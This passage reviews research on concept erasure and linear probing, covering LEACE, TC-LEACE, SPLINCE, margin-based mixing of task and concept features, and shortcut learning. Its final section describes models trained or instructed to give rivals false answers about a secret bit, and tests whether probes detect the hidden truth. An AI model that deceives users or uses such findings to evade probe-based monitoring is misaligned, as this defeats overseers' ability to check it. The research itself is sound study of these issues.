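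Adversarial training even made clean classifiers depend on the concept. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a MultiNLI classifier for six passes on data with κ = 0.5, then switched to adversarial training. Its spuriousness score rose soon after. Part of that rise may have come from the new training data, because ordinary training on correlated MultiNLI data also makes a classifier depend on negation.

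Synthetic-Text gives clearer evidence against the method. Ordinary training on this dataset left the spuriousness score at zero even when sentence length was correlated with the task label. Adversarial training also left it at zero when no labels were flipped, but raised it when 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped at random, with larger increases at higher κ. When a clean classifier was then trained adversarially at high κ, adding or removing the padding words changed its predicted probabilities more than it had before that training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the effect.

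Elazar and Goldberg had already found in 2018 that adversarial removal could look more successful than it was. The accuracy of the probe inside the training loop fell to chance, but the encoder's representations still contained information about the demographic attribute, which a new probe trained on them afterwards could predict. The data were balanced, so a correlation between the labels could not explain the new probe's success.

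Kumar and colleagues object to treating this as a failure in every case, because a classifier may not use a concept that remains in its representation. The concept can be easy to decode and still have no effect on the one weighted sum that the final layer computes. The remaining information does no harm if the aim is only to stop this classifier from acting on the concept. It does matter if someone will retrain the final layer or share the representations, since a new classifier can use any part of them.

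### The cost of driving a probe to chance

Suppose the aim is complete independence, so that the representation carries no information about the concept, even through the task label. Every prediction made from it must then be independent of the concept. In the example with κ = 0.9, a classifier would have to predict "contradiction" for the same share *t* of pairs with and without a negation word. But 90% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and only 10% of those without one are, so the classifier must be wrong on at least |0.9 − *t*| of the pairs with negation and |*t* − 0.1| of the pairs without it. These two error rates average at least 40%, so the classifier can be at most 60% accurate.

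*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit. It defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the altered representation and the concept. The altered representation can then keep at most H(*X* | *A*) bits about the original representation *X*, which is the uncertainty left about *X* once the concept *A* is known. The same reasoning applies to the task label. At κ = 0.9, a perfectly erased representation can carry at most 0.47 of the one bit needed to determine a balanced task label, and at κ = 1 it can carry none.

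Many removal methods have a more modest aim called linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. This holds exactly when the average representation is the same for examples with and without the concept. Every weighted sum of the coordinates then has the same average in both groups. The groups can still differ in other ways, so a nonlinear probe may be able to tell them apart.

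LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) meets this condition with a formula, without repeated training. It first whitens the representations, stretching and rotating them so that every direction has the same variance. It then finds the direction in which the averages of the two concept groups differ, removes each representation's component in that direction, and reverses the whitening. For a binary concept, this removes only one dimension. LEACE changes the representations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear map (with a constant added) that makes the two averages equal.

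A fully trained logistic probe must output a constant on the data used to fit LEACE, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues point out that this score only confirms that the formula worked. It gives no information about new data, nonlinear probes or differences within a task class.

### Why equal averages conflict

Removing the concept within each task class differs from making the overall averages equal. He and colleagues prove that when the task and concept labels are correlated, a representation cannot satisfy both conditions and keep a linear task signal.

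Suppose that, within each task class, the average representation is the same with and without the concept. Call the averages *g*₁ for task label 1 and *g*₀ for task label 0. As before, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of examples with and without the concept that have task label 1, and β is π₁ − π₀. The overall averages are then

- with the concept: π₁*g*₁ + (1 − π₁)*g*₀
- without the concept: π₀*g*₁ + (1 − π₀)*g*₀

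and their difference is β(*g*₁ − *g*₀). If the overall averages are equal as well, this difference is zero. Correlated labels mean that β is not zero, so *g*₁ must equal *g*₀. By the condition for linear guardedness, no linear classifier can then predict the task label better than a constant.

He and colleagues prove a counterpart for nonlinear methods. Suppose a concept is correlated with the task label. If a representation is completely independent of the concept, as it would be after perfect erasure, but still carries information about the label, it must also carry information about the concept within at least one task class.

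The two targets are different even when the task and concept labels are uncorrelated. Suppose the labels are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the representation records only whether they differ. The representation alone then gives no information about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

The proof also shows how LEACE can harm a classifier. Suppose a linear score is higher for contradictions than for other pairs by a distance *d*, whether or not a negation word is present. With κ = 0.9 and balanced labels, β is 0.8. For pairs with and without a negation word to have the same average score overall, those with one must score 0.8*d* lower than those without one that have the same task label. A contradiction with a negation word then scores on average only 0.2*d* above a non-contradiction without one, and 81% of comparisons between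 a contradiction and a non-contradiction are of this kind. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, this shift lowers a task AUROC of 0.90 to 0.66.

This may help explain why adversarial training made clean classifiers depend on the concept. Lowering the scores of examples with the concept makes a linear probe less successful, so the adversarial objective can reward a dependence in the opposite direction to the correlation. The spuriousness score would not show the direction of the dependence because it takes an absolute value.

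### Erasing within each task class

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), from He and colleagues, keeps LEACE's method but changes its target. It finds the difference between the concept averages within each task class and removes both differences, which takes away at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires examples labeled for both task and concept, but the result is a single map that works on new representations whose labels are unknown.

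TC-LEACE deliberately leaves the overall averages unequal by just the amount that the correlation between the labels implies, so a linear probe for the concept should still beat chance. This is consistent with successful removal leaving a probe near the label-only baseline, but a score near that baseline would not confirm that the removal had succeeded. To check for remaining information, He and colleagues calculated AUROC only from comparisons between examples with the same task label.

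They tested both methods on the chest X-rays described earlier, where the task label is a collapsed lung and the concept is a chest tube. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO representations of new patients. The overall probe received only the representation, while the probes scored within diagnoses also received the true task label. Each concept score comes from a linear probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data, except where the table specifies a linear probe.

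| What the score measures | Unaltered | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a probe could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. But LEACE had made the task label harder to read, which lowered the overall score to 0.804, well below the label-only baseline of 0.886. A hospital that compared only those two overall numbers would find no sign that the representations contained information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implied.

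Overall scores are just as misleading for comparing the two methods. TC-LEACE appears to leak more, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE, but the two are nearly equal within diagnoses. TC-LEACE also preserved much more of the linear task signal, lowering the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.042, while LEACE lowered it by 0.176. The neural network's AUROC fell little under either method, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for linear classifiers to detect without removing it.

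Some of what a linear probe found within diagnoses arose because the map was fitted on one set of patients and applied to another. To separate this from the effect that the proof predicts, He and colleagues later fitted each method on the representations to be released. A linear probe still detected tubes after LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483, about chance.

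Another removal method made tubes easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis. It subtracts from each representation the part that a regression on the concept predicts, which here is the overall difference between images with and without a tube. Much of that difference comes from collapsed lungs, so the subtraction moves images with tubes away from other images with the same diagnosis. For RAD-DINO, the AUROC of a neural-network probe within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

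The X-ray results are limited because only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, which leaves few examples for fitting and testing in that diagnosis group. The X-rays also provide only one value of β. To test how the effects vary with the strength of the correlation, He and colleagues used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, with |β| ranging from 0 to 0.684, and representations from four general-purpose image encoders.

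After LEACE, linear probes without the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Within task classes, the networks reached 0.860 to 0.900 and kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. Most pairs of task and concept labels are only weakly correlated, so these high scores mainly show that a linear method does not stop nonlinear probes. Correlation had a more visible effect on linear probes. With CLIP representations, a linear probe that knew the task label averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations.

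On CelebA, TC-LEACE also helped only when the correlation was strong. He and colleagues measured the loss in task AUROC that comes from comparing people with different values of the concept, which is where, according to their theory, LEACE hurts performance. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss in the most correlated third of task-concept pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the least correlated third. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant on the statistical test they had chosen in advance, after correcting for multiple hypotheses.

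### Keeping the task signal while equalising the averages

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, kept the target of equal overall averages and added a condition to protect the task. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the covariance between the representation and the concept zero while leaving the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and for a binary label it is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. SPLINCE therefore preserves the difference between the average representations of the task classes. It uses the linear map that meets both conditions while changing the representations least. For two binary labels, the method works as long as the difference between the task class averages and the difference between the concept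 class averages do not lie along the same direction.

The proof by He and colleagues also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the task averages apart and makes the overall concept averages equal, so when the labels are correlated, the concept averages must differ within at least one task class.

SPLINCE also does not always preserve more usable task information than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either method. Both methods discard the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left. An invertible linear map converts one result into the other, so a retrained classifier can compensate for the difference. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUROC of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

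The arrangement matters when the retraining includes regularisation, or when the final layer stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on two datasets. In short biographies, the task was to identify professors and the concept was gender. In online comments, the task was to detect toxicity and the concept was language. They varied the correlation between task and concept in the training data and used test data where the two were uncorrelated. At stronger correlations, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE, both overall and in the worst group.

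One experiment kept the final layer fixed and used language models to continue sentences about people in various professions. The aim was to remove stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by an estimated 3.59 before removal, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual gender score, the estimated multiplier was 15.71 before removal, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE.

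SPLINCE thus made this model respond more strongly to factual gender than it had originally. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of when keeping the task covariance will help. They also warn that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

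### Privacy and fairness

He and colleagues defend removal within task classes for one privacy problem. A hospital shares representations so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The recipients may learn the diagnosis, from which they can infer that a patient probably had a chest tube. Preventing that inference would damage the permitted use, so the hospital should limit only what the representations reveal beyond the diagnosis. This standard does not protect patients from correct guesses based on the diagnosis, and it requires the hospital to know in advance which task it is authorising.

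*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* considers a data provider that shares representations with customers for many purposes and wants to hide the gender or race of the people who produced the data. The provider has no single task label to condition on, so the natural target is to remove the concept across the whole population. Performance will then drop on every task correlated with the concept.

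For fairness, the target depends on which inequality one wants to prevent. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give favourable decisions at the same rate to each group, and linear guardedness is its counterpart for average scores. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in each group among people with the same true label, which is closer to removing the concept within each task class. Someone who thinks discrimination produced the correlation in the data may prefer demographic parity, because conditioning on the task label accepts that label as legitimate. In medicine, He and colleagues warn that removing information about race or sex across the whole population would also suppress real differences in how common a disease is.

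Holstege and colleagues consider a hiring system in which erasing gender from CVs could also erase information about professions that men and women enter at different rates. They judge SPLINCE partly by its accuracy in the worst group, which is not the same as equal rates of favourable decisions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also notes that fair outcomes may not require complete erasure. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who want fair decisions should constrain the classifier's predictions, where they can measure the constraint directly, instead of its representation.

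## Why a probe reads task features even when concept features suffice

Task features make a probe more accurate when the concept features are missing or imperfect. A probe can also use task features even when the concept features alone give 100% accuracy, because adding the task features can separate the training examples by a wider margin.

### When task features improve accuracy

In the experiment where a probe's accuracy rose with κ from about 94.5%, Kumar and colleagues also found that the probe fell further behind a clean probe in the minority groups as κ increased. The probe was relying more on task features, although the concept features were still present.

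A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the concept features amount to a single score, normally distributed with the same variance for examples with and without the concept, and that a probe using only this score is 94.5% accurate. Suppose also that the representation reveals the task label and κ is 0.9. The best probe then needs stronger evidence from the concept score to contradict the task label. Its accuracy is 98.9% in the majority groups and 81.9% in the minority groups, or 97.2% overall. Compared with the probe that uses only the concept score, it is 2.7 percentage points more accurate overall but 12.6 points less accurate in the minority groups.

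Here the task features make the probe more accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would use them if they didn't improve accuracy. Kumar and colleagues answer that question with a proof about probes that maximise the margin.

### Margin and logistic regression

When the concept features separate the two concept classes perfectly, many different linear probes classify every training example correctly. They differ in how close their boundaries come to the examples. With concept labels of +1 and −1, the margin of a probe with weights *w* and constant *b* is

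margin = the smallest value, over all training examples, of *y*_p(*w* · *z* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. This is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and it is positive only if the probe gets every example right. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier for which this distance is largest.

Researchers usually fit probes by logistic regression, whose loss does not explicitly include the margin. For an example with signed score *m* = *y*_p(*w* · *z* + *b*), the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is never quite zero. Once a probe classifies every example correctly, multiplying *w* and *b* by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss. If ‖*w*‖ is 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one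 at distance 2. Training therefore moves the boundary away from the nearest examples to keep lowering the total loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier when the classes are linearly separable. Convergence is very slow, because the remaining error after *t* steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, a rate that *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also discusses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, says that late in training the weights grow longer while their direction slowly rotates. A probe trained for a few minutes may therefore be far from the maximum-margin probe.

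### Four points

Take a representation with just two numbers, a task feature and a concept feature. The sign of each feature gives the corresponding label, so either feature is enough to predict its own label perfectly. The training set has four examples:

| (Task feature, concept feature) | Concept label | Group | Distance from concept-only boundary | Distance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
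| (2, 1) | +1 | Majority | 1 | 2.12 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | Majority | 1 | 2.12 |
| (−2, 5) | +1 | Minority | 5 | 2.12 |
| (2, −5) | −1 | Minority | 5 | 2.12 |

A probe that uses only the concept feature has a margin of 1, while one that weights both features equally has a margin of 3/√2, about 2.12. This is the maximum because moving weight towards the task feature would bring the minority points closer to the boundary, and moving it towards the concept feature would bring the majority points closer.

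Both probes classify all four points correctly, so accuracy on those points doesn't distinguish them. A new example at (−2, 1) has the concept. The concept-only probe classifies it correctly, but the equal-weight probe adds −2 and 1, gets a negative score and misclassifies it.

"Majority" and "minority" here indicate only whether the task and concept labels agree. There are two points of each kind, so κ is 0.5 and the task label does not help predict the concept. The maximum-margin probe still uses the task feature because of where the points lie. Balancing the four groups therefore does not guarantee that a probe won't use task features.

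If the minority points are moved to (−2, 1) and (2, −1), all four points are at distance 1 from the concept-only boundary. Any weight on the task feature, positive or negative, brings two of them closer, so the concept-only probe has the largest margin. This remains true if the training set has a thousand copies of each majority point and one of each minority point, because copying a point does not change its distance from the boundary.

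### Lemma 3.1 and its proof

Lemma 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues gives a general condition for this kind of mixing. It applies to a maximum-margin probe on a frozen representation centred on zero, so that the probe needs no constant, and it has three assumptions:

1. The task features *z*_m and the concept features *z*_p occupy separate coordinates.
2. The concept features alone can separate the two concept classes perfectly.
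3. Consider the examples nearest the boundary of the best concept-only probe. Some weighted sum of their task features has the same sign as the concept label on every one of them.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe gives the task features non-zero weight. In the first four-point example, the nearest examples are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the task feature has the same sign as the concept label in both. After the minority points move, the nearest examples include (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which have the same concept label but task features of opposite sign, so the third assumption fails.

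The proof starts with the best concept-only probe and tilts it slightly. Scale its weights *w* so that the nearest examples have a signed score of exactly 1. Let *u* be a direction of length 1 in the task features that satisfies the third assumption, and define a family of probes

*c*_α(*z*) = α(*w* · *z*_p) + ‖*w*‖ √(1 − α²) (*u* · *z*_m),

where α = 1 gives the concept-only probe and smaller values add more of the task features. The weights have length ‖*w*‖ for every α, so a higher signed score always means a greater distance from the boundary.

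For one of the nearest examples, the signed score changes from 1 to

α + ‖*w*‖ √(1 − α²) β,

where β = *y*_p(*u* · *z*_m) is positive by the third assumption. At α = 0.99, the first term has lost 0.01, while the square root in the second term has already reached 0.14. As α gets closer to 1, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so for a small enough tilt the score exceeds 1 however small β is.

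Tilting the probe toward the task features may lower the signed scores of the remaining examples. But those scores started above 1, and there are finitely many of them, so a small enough tilt keeps them all above 1. The tilted probe then has a larger margin than the best probe that doesn't use the task features, so the maximum-margin probe must use them.

In the first four-point example, every α from about 0.54 up to 1 gives a larger margin than the concept-only probe, and the best value is 0.71. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient when the representation has a single concept feature. The same proof with the roles of task and concept exchanged shows why a main-task classifier may use concept features it does not need, which was the second step of their argument about adversarial training.

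The lemma does not determine how much weight the task features get, which can be trivial. Shrinking the task feature in the first example to a tenth of its size moves the points with the concept to (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 5). The best probe still uses the task feature, as the lemma implies, but this raises the margin only from 1 to 1.02, and the task feature contributes 4% as much as the concept feature to the score of a majority point.

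### Geometric skew

Lemma 3.1 generalises a result that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved for ordinary classifiers in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They asked why an image classifier would rely on the background when the object's shape is enough to identify it. For a probe, the concept features correspond to the shape and the task features to the background.

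Their explanation starts with the minimum length a weight vector needs to give every training example a signed score of at least 1. This length is the inverse of the margin, so hard examples close to the boundary require a longer weight vector. On images of handwritten digits, the required length grew as they added training examples. They take this growth as given and suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more hard examples.

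The minority groups have fewer examples, so a shorter weight vector is usually enough to classify them by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between this length and the length needed for all examples a geometric skew. Because of this gap, a classifier can use the background for the majority and need shape only for the minority. Its weight vector is then shorter than if it classified everything by shape, so its margin is wider.

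Let *r* be the length needed for the minority divided by the length needed for everything. If the background feature is always +1 or −1, and is unrelated to the shape features among examples with the same label, its weight *w*_b in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_b ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

At *r* = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background lowers an example's signed score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that had a score of 1. At *r* = 0.8 the weight is at most 0.25, so the same change lowers the score by at most 0.5.

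Nagarajan and colleagues divided the ten digits into two classes of five and added a binary feature to the images. They raised the feature's rate of agreement with the class from 50% to 100% in the training data, then tested on images where the two always disagreed. The maximum-margin classifier's accuracy fell as the agreement rose, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the training classes.

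Kumar and colleagues drop three of the conditions behind this result. Their task features can take any values and can depend on the concept features among examples with the same concept label, and the required weight length does not have to grow with the data. They replace these conditions with one on the nearest examples, but they no longer bound the weight.

### Statistical skew

Group sizes affect a probe trained for a finite time, although they do not directly affect the maximum-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. It occurs even when the geometry favours the concept-only probe, as in the modified example with points (2, 1), (−2, 1) and their mirror images.

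Suppose a share κ of the training examples are copies of the majority points. At the start of training every example has about the same loss, so the first updates follow the average example, and the task feature gets a push proportional to 2κ − 1. Under exponential loss, e^(−*m*), which behaves much like logistic loss and is easier to analyse, the best task weight is

¼ ln(κ / (1 − κ))

whatever the concept weight is. At κ = 0.9 this is 0.55, which adds or subtracts 1.1 from each score. The concept weight has to exceed 1.1 before the probe gets the minority points right. It does keep growing, so the probe's direction eventually approaches the concept-only one, but it grows with the logarithm of training time. Each further increase of 1 takes about 2.7 times as much training in total.

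Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of tasks with no geometric skew. After *t* training steps, the unneeded feature's contribution relative to that of the useful features is proportional to 1/ln *t*, and it is larger when the correlation is stronger. At that rate, the contribution that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps to halve.

They tested this effect separately by making two copies of a set of images. The extra feature agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed with it in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any added reliance on the feature had to come from how often it agreed with the label. Networks trained on the unequal version were more vulnerable to changes in the feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10,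 a collection of small photographs.

Regularisation makes the effect permanent because a penalty on large weights stops the concept weight from growing, so the probe never reaches the maximum-margin direction. In the modified example, a regularised logistic probe uses the task feature at any κ above 0.5. Raising the task weight slightly from zero helps each majority example exactly as much as it hurts each minority example, and there are more majority examples. Something similar happens when no linear probe can separate the classes, because the loss then normally has a single finite minimum, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains, and every example influences where it lies.

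Kumar and colleagues' probes were probably closer to this situation than to the maximum-margin limit. Each probe received about 250 updates, in batches of 32, from either one pass over at most 8,000 real examples or ten passes over 800 synthetic ones. Much of the mixing in their experiments may therefore come from group frequencies, which their proof does not cover.

### Large task features and noise

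In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show how strong the mixing can become after long training. In each of their examples, one feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. A second feature is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and another 298 are random noise. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

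After 50,000 passes through the data, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was below 40%. The classifier was right on about 90% of test examples where the large feature agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed. A classifier that used only the perfect feature would have scored 100% on both groups.

The length of the weight vector again explains this. The large feature is ten times the size of the perfect one, so a tenth of the weight has the same effect on the score. Relying on the large feature alone would misclassify the minority examples, but with hundreds of noise features the classifier can memorise those few examples by their individual noise, with little effect on the others. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the large feature than on the perfect one when the minority is small enough, the noise has enough dimensions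 and the large feature is large enough. This can happen even with more training examples than features.

Probing a trained classifier may create similar conditions. RoBERTa's representation has 768 dimensions, and training on the main task has probably made the task features large. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found that in the extreme case where two labels always agree, probes mostly followed the larger feature, meaning the one that moved the average activations more.

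As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that push every example towards the same signed score instead of rewarding ever larger scores. In their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same signed score must rely only on the perfect feature. This works because their perfect feature has the same size in every example. But in the first four-point example, the concept feature varies from 1 to 5, and the probe that gives every point the same signed score mixes the features equally.

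Least squares gives the same mixed probe. With a weight of one third on each feature, every score in that example equals its label, so the squared error is zero. A probe can therefore mix the features without being trained to maximise the margin. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks, which can still rely on a shortcut when trained with squared error and a penalty that keeps their margins small.

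### The angle between probe directions

The results assume that task and concept features occupy separate coordinates, but they also hold if the features lie along any two sets of directions at right angles to each other, because rotating the whole representation preserves all distances. In a real network, the two sets of directions may overlap. A probe pointing exactly along the direction in which the concept moves the representation would then also respond to the task features, so overlap can add to the mixing that can occur even when the features are separate.

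Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper, measured this overlap while training two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At every layer, Singh fitted one linear probe for the task label and another for a shortcut, then computed the absolute cosine of the angle between their weights *w*_t and *w*_s:

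|*w*_t · *w*_s| / (‖*w*_t‖ ‖*w*_s‖).

The value is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line.

Two of the shortcuts were artificial additions to SST-2, a sentiment dataset. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third occurs naturally in MultiNLI, where a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is more likely to follow from it. Singh varied how much of the training data contained or fitted the shortcut. When the share of training examples with the capitalisation shortcut rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

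Singh then trained on larger sets of 10,000 examples at the 99% level. With capitalisation, the final cosine was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, or angles of about 74 and 77 degrees. With speaker prefixes it was below 0.01 for both, even though probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh also tried a training penalty that discourages overlap between the two directions, and measured accuracy on data without the shortcut correlation:

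| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task direction, and that being easy to decode is not enough to make it harmful. The capitalisation results fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 percentage points and both declines are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence in separate training runs, so the results need to be replicated.

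Small cosines are also hard to interpret. The SST-2 probes were trained on at most 100 examples in a space with many more dimensions, so under the usual ways of fitting a probe, their weights lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. Two random directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08. During training, Llama's cosine in the deeper layers was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for speaker prefixes, about the same as for word overlap, although Singh treats speaker prefixes as a harmless case and word overlap as a harmful one.

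The shortcut was balanced in the SST-2 probing examples, unlike in the data used to train the language models. Any overlap there probably comes from how the models had learned to represent the two properties, and not from a correlation in the probes' own training data, which causes the statistical skew. Singh measured accuracy at many levels of correlation but reports the cosine only at 99%, so the paper doesn't show whether the two directions move closer together as the correlation grows.

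## What a probe measures when two labels always agree in training

A probe may use unnecessary task features because they widen its margin. A more basic problem arises when the two labels agree on every training example, so that κ = 1. Suppose a researcher trains one probe for negation and another for contradiction, with the same settings, on sentence pairs in which every contradiction contains a negation word and no other pair does. The optimiser receives the same representations and labels both times, so the two probes get the same weights. Nothing in the training data makes the result a negation probe rather than a contradiction probe. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

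Perfect aliasing is a different problem from a poor probe or a representation that lacks the information. A poor probe makes mistakes on held-out examples that resemble its training data, and more data may reduce them. If the representation contains neither label, every probe scores near chance. Under perfect aliasing, a probe can be right on every held-out example, and more examples of the same kind will not show which label it follows. The label-only baseline doesn't help because its accuracy is 100% at κ = 1. The minority-group comparison that Kumar and colleagues used doesn't help either, because those groups are empty.

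### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a game in which two labels agree in one setting and disagree in another. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as the value of an access flag. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks a language model for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
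| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters. The prompt assigns each letter to a bit, and the assignment changes from trial to trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit. Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing the game well and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. Linear probes read the representation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered.

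An ally-fitted probe learned from about 350 ally trials, on which the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Jayabahu then scored it on about 150 rival trials, on which they are opposites. The AUROC for the truth compares rival trials whose true bit is 1 with those whose true bit is 0. For the prescribed answer, the two trials in each comparison swap places. Every comparison that counts as correct for the truth counts as wrong for the prescribed answer, and a tie counts as half for both. Therefore

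AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model or layer. Jayabahu's measurements satisfied the equation to within rounding error in all 751 cases, which confirms only that the code worked.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 as a truth detector must therefore have an AUROC of 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. If the representation had lost the information, the AUROC would be near 0.5. A score far below 0.5 means the probe still ranks the trials by something closely related to the truth, but in reverse order.

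The next table gives AUROCs for the truth on rival trials, using representations from each model's final layer. The mixed-fitted probes learned the true bit from 700 trials with both allies and rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
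| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fitted probe perfectly ranked the trials on which the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006, using the same activations, so the low score does not show that Gemma had learned to hide the truth. The true bit equals the prescribed answer on ally trials and is its opposite on rival trials, so giving weight to the prescribed answer helps on one half of the mixed training data and hurts on the other. A linear probe that could read only the prescribed answer and the user's role would fail on this mixture, so the mixed-fitted probe was not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed.

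The ally-fitted probes did not always invert. The two Llama models in the table started from the same weights and differed only in training settings, yet their scores were 0.056 and 0.815. The Llama model with the higher score had learned to tell every rival that the bit was 1, and the Mistral model told every rival that it was 0. Scores also varied by layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe separated the rival trials correctly in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was zero from layer 29 to the last layer, 42.

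Even an inverted score is somewhat ambiguous. The Gemma models that learned from rewards always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so the probe may have detected either what the rules required or what the model was about to say. Telling these apart would require trials on which the model makes a mistake.

### Two perfect probes that disagree

Jayabahu also showed that refitting a probe can change which label it follows. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights fixed, and 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and froze it, then compared it with new probes fitted on ally trials under each of the other 14 instructions.

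On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the instruction with the largest gap, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080.

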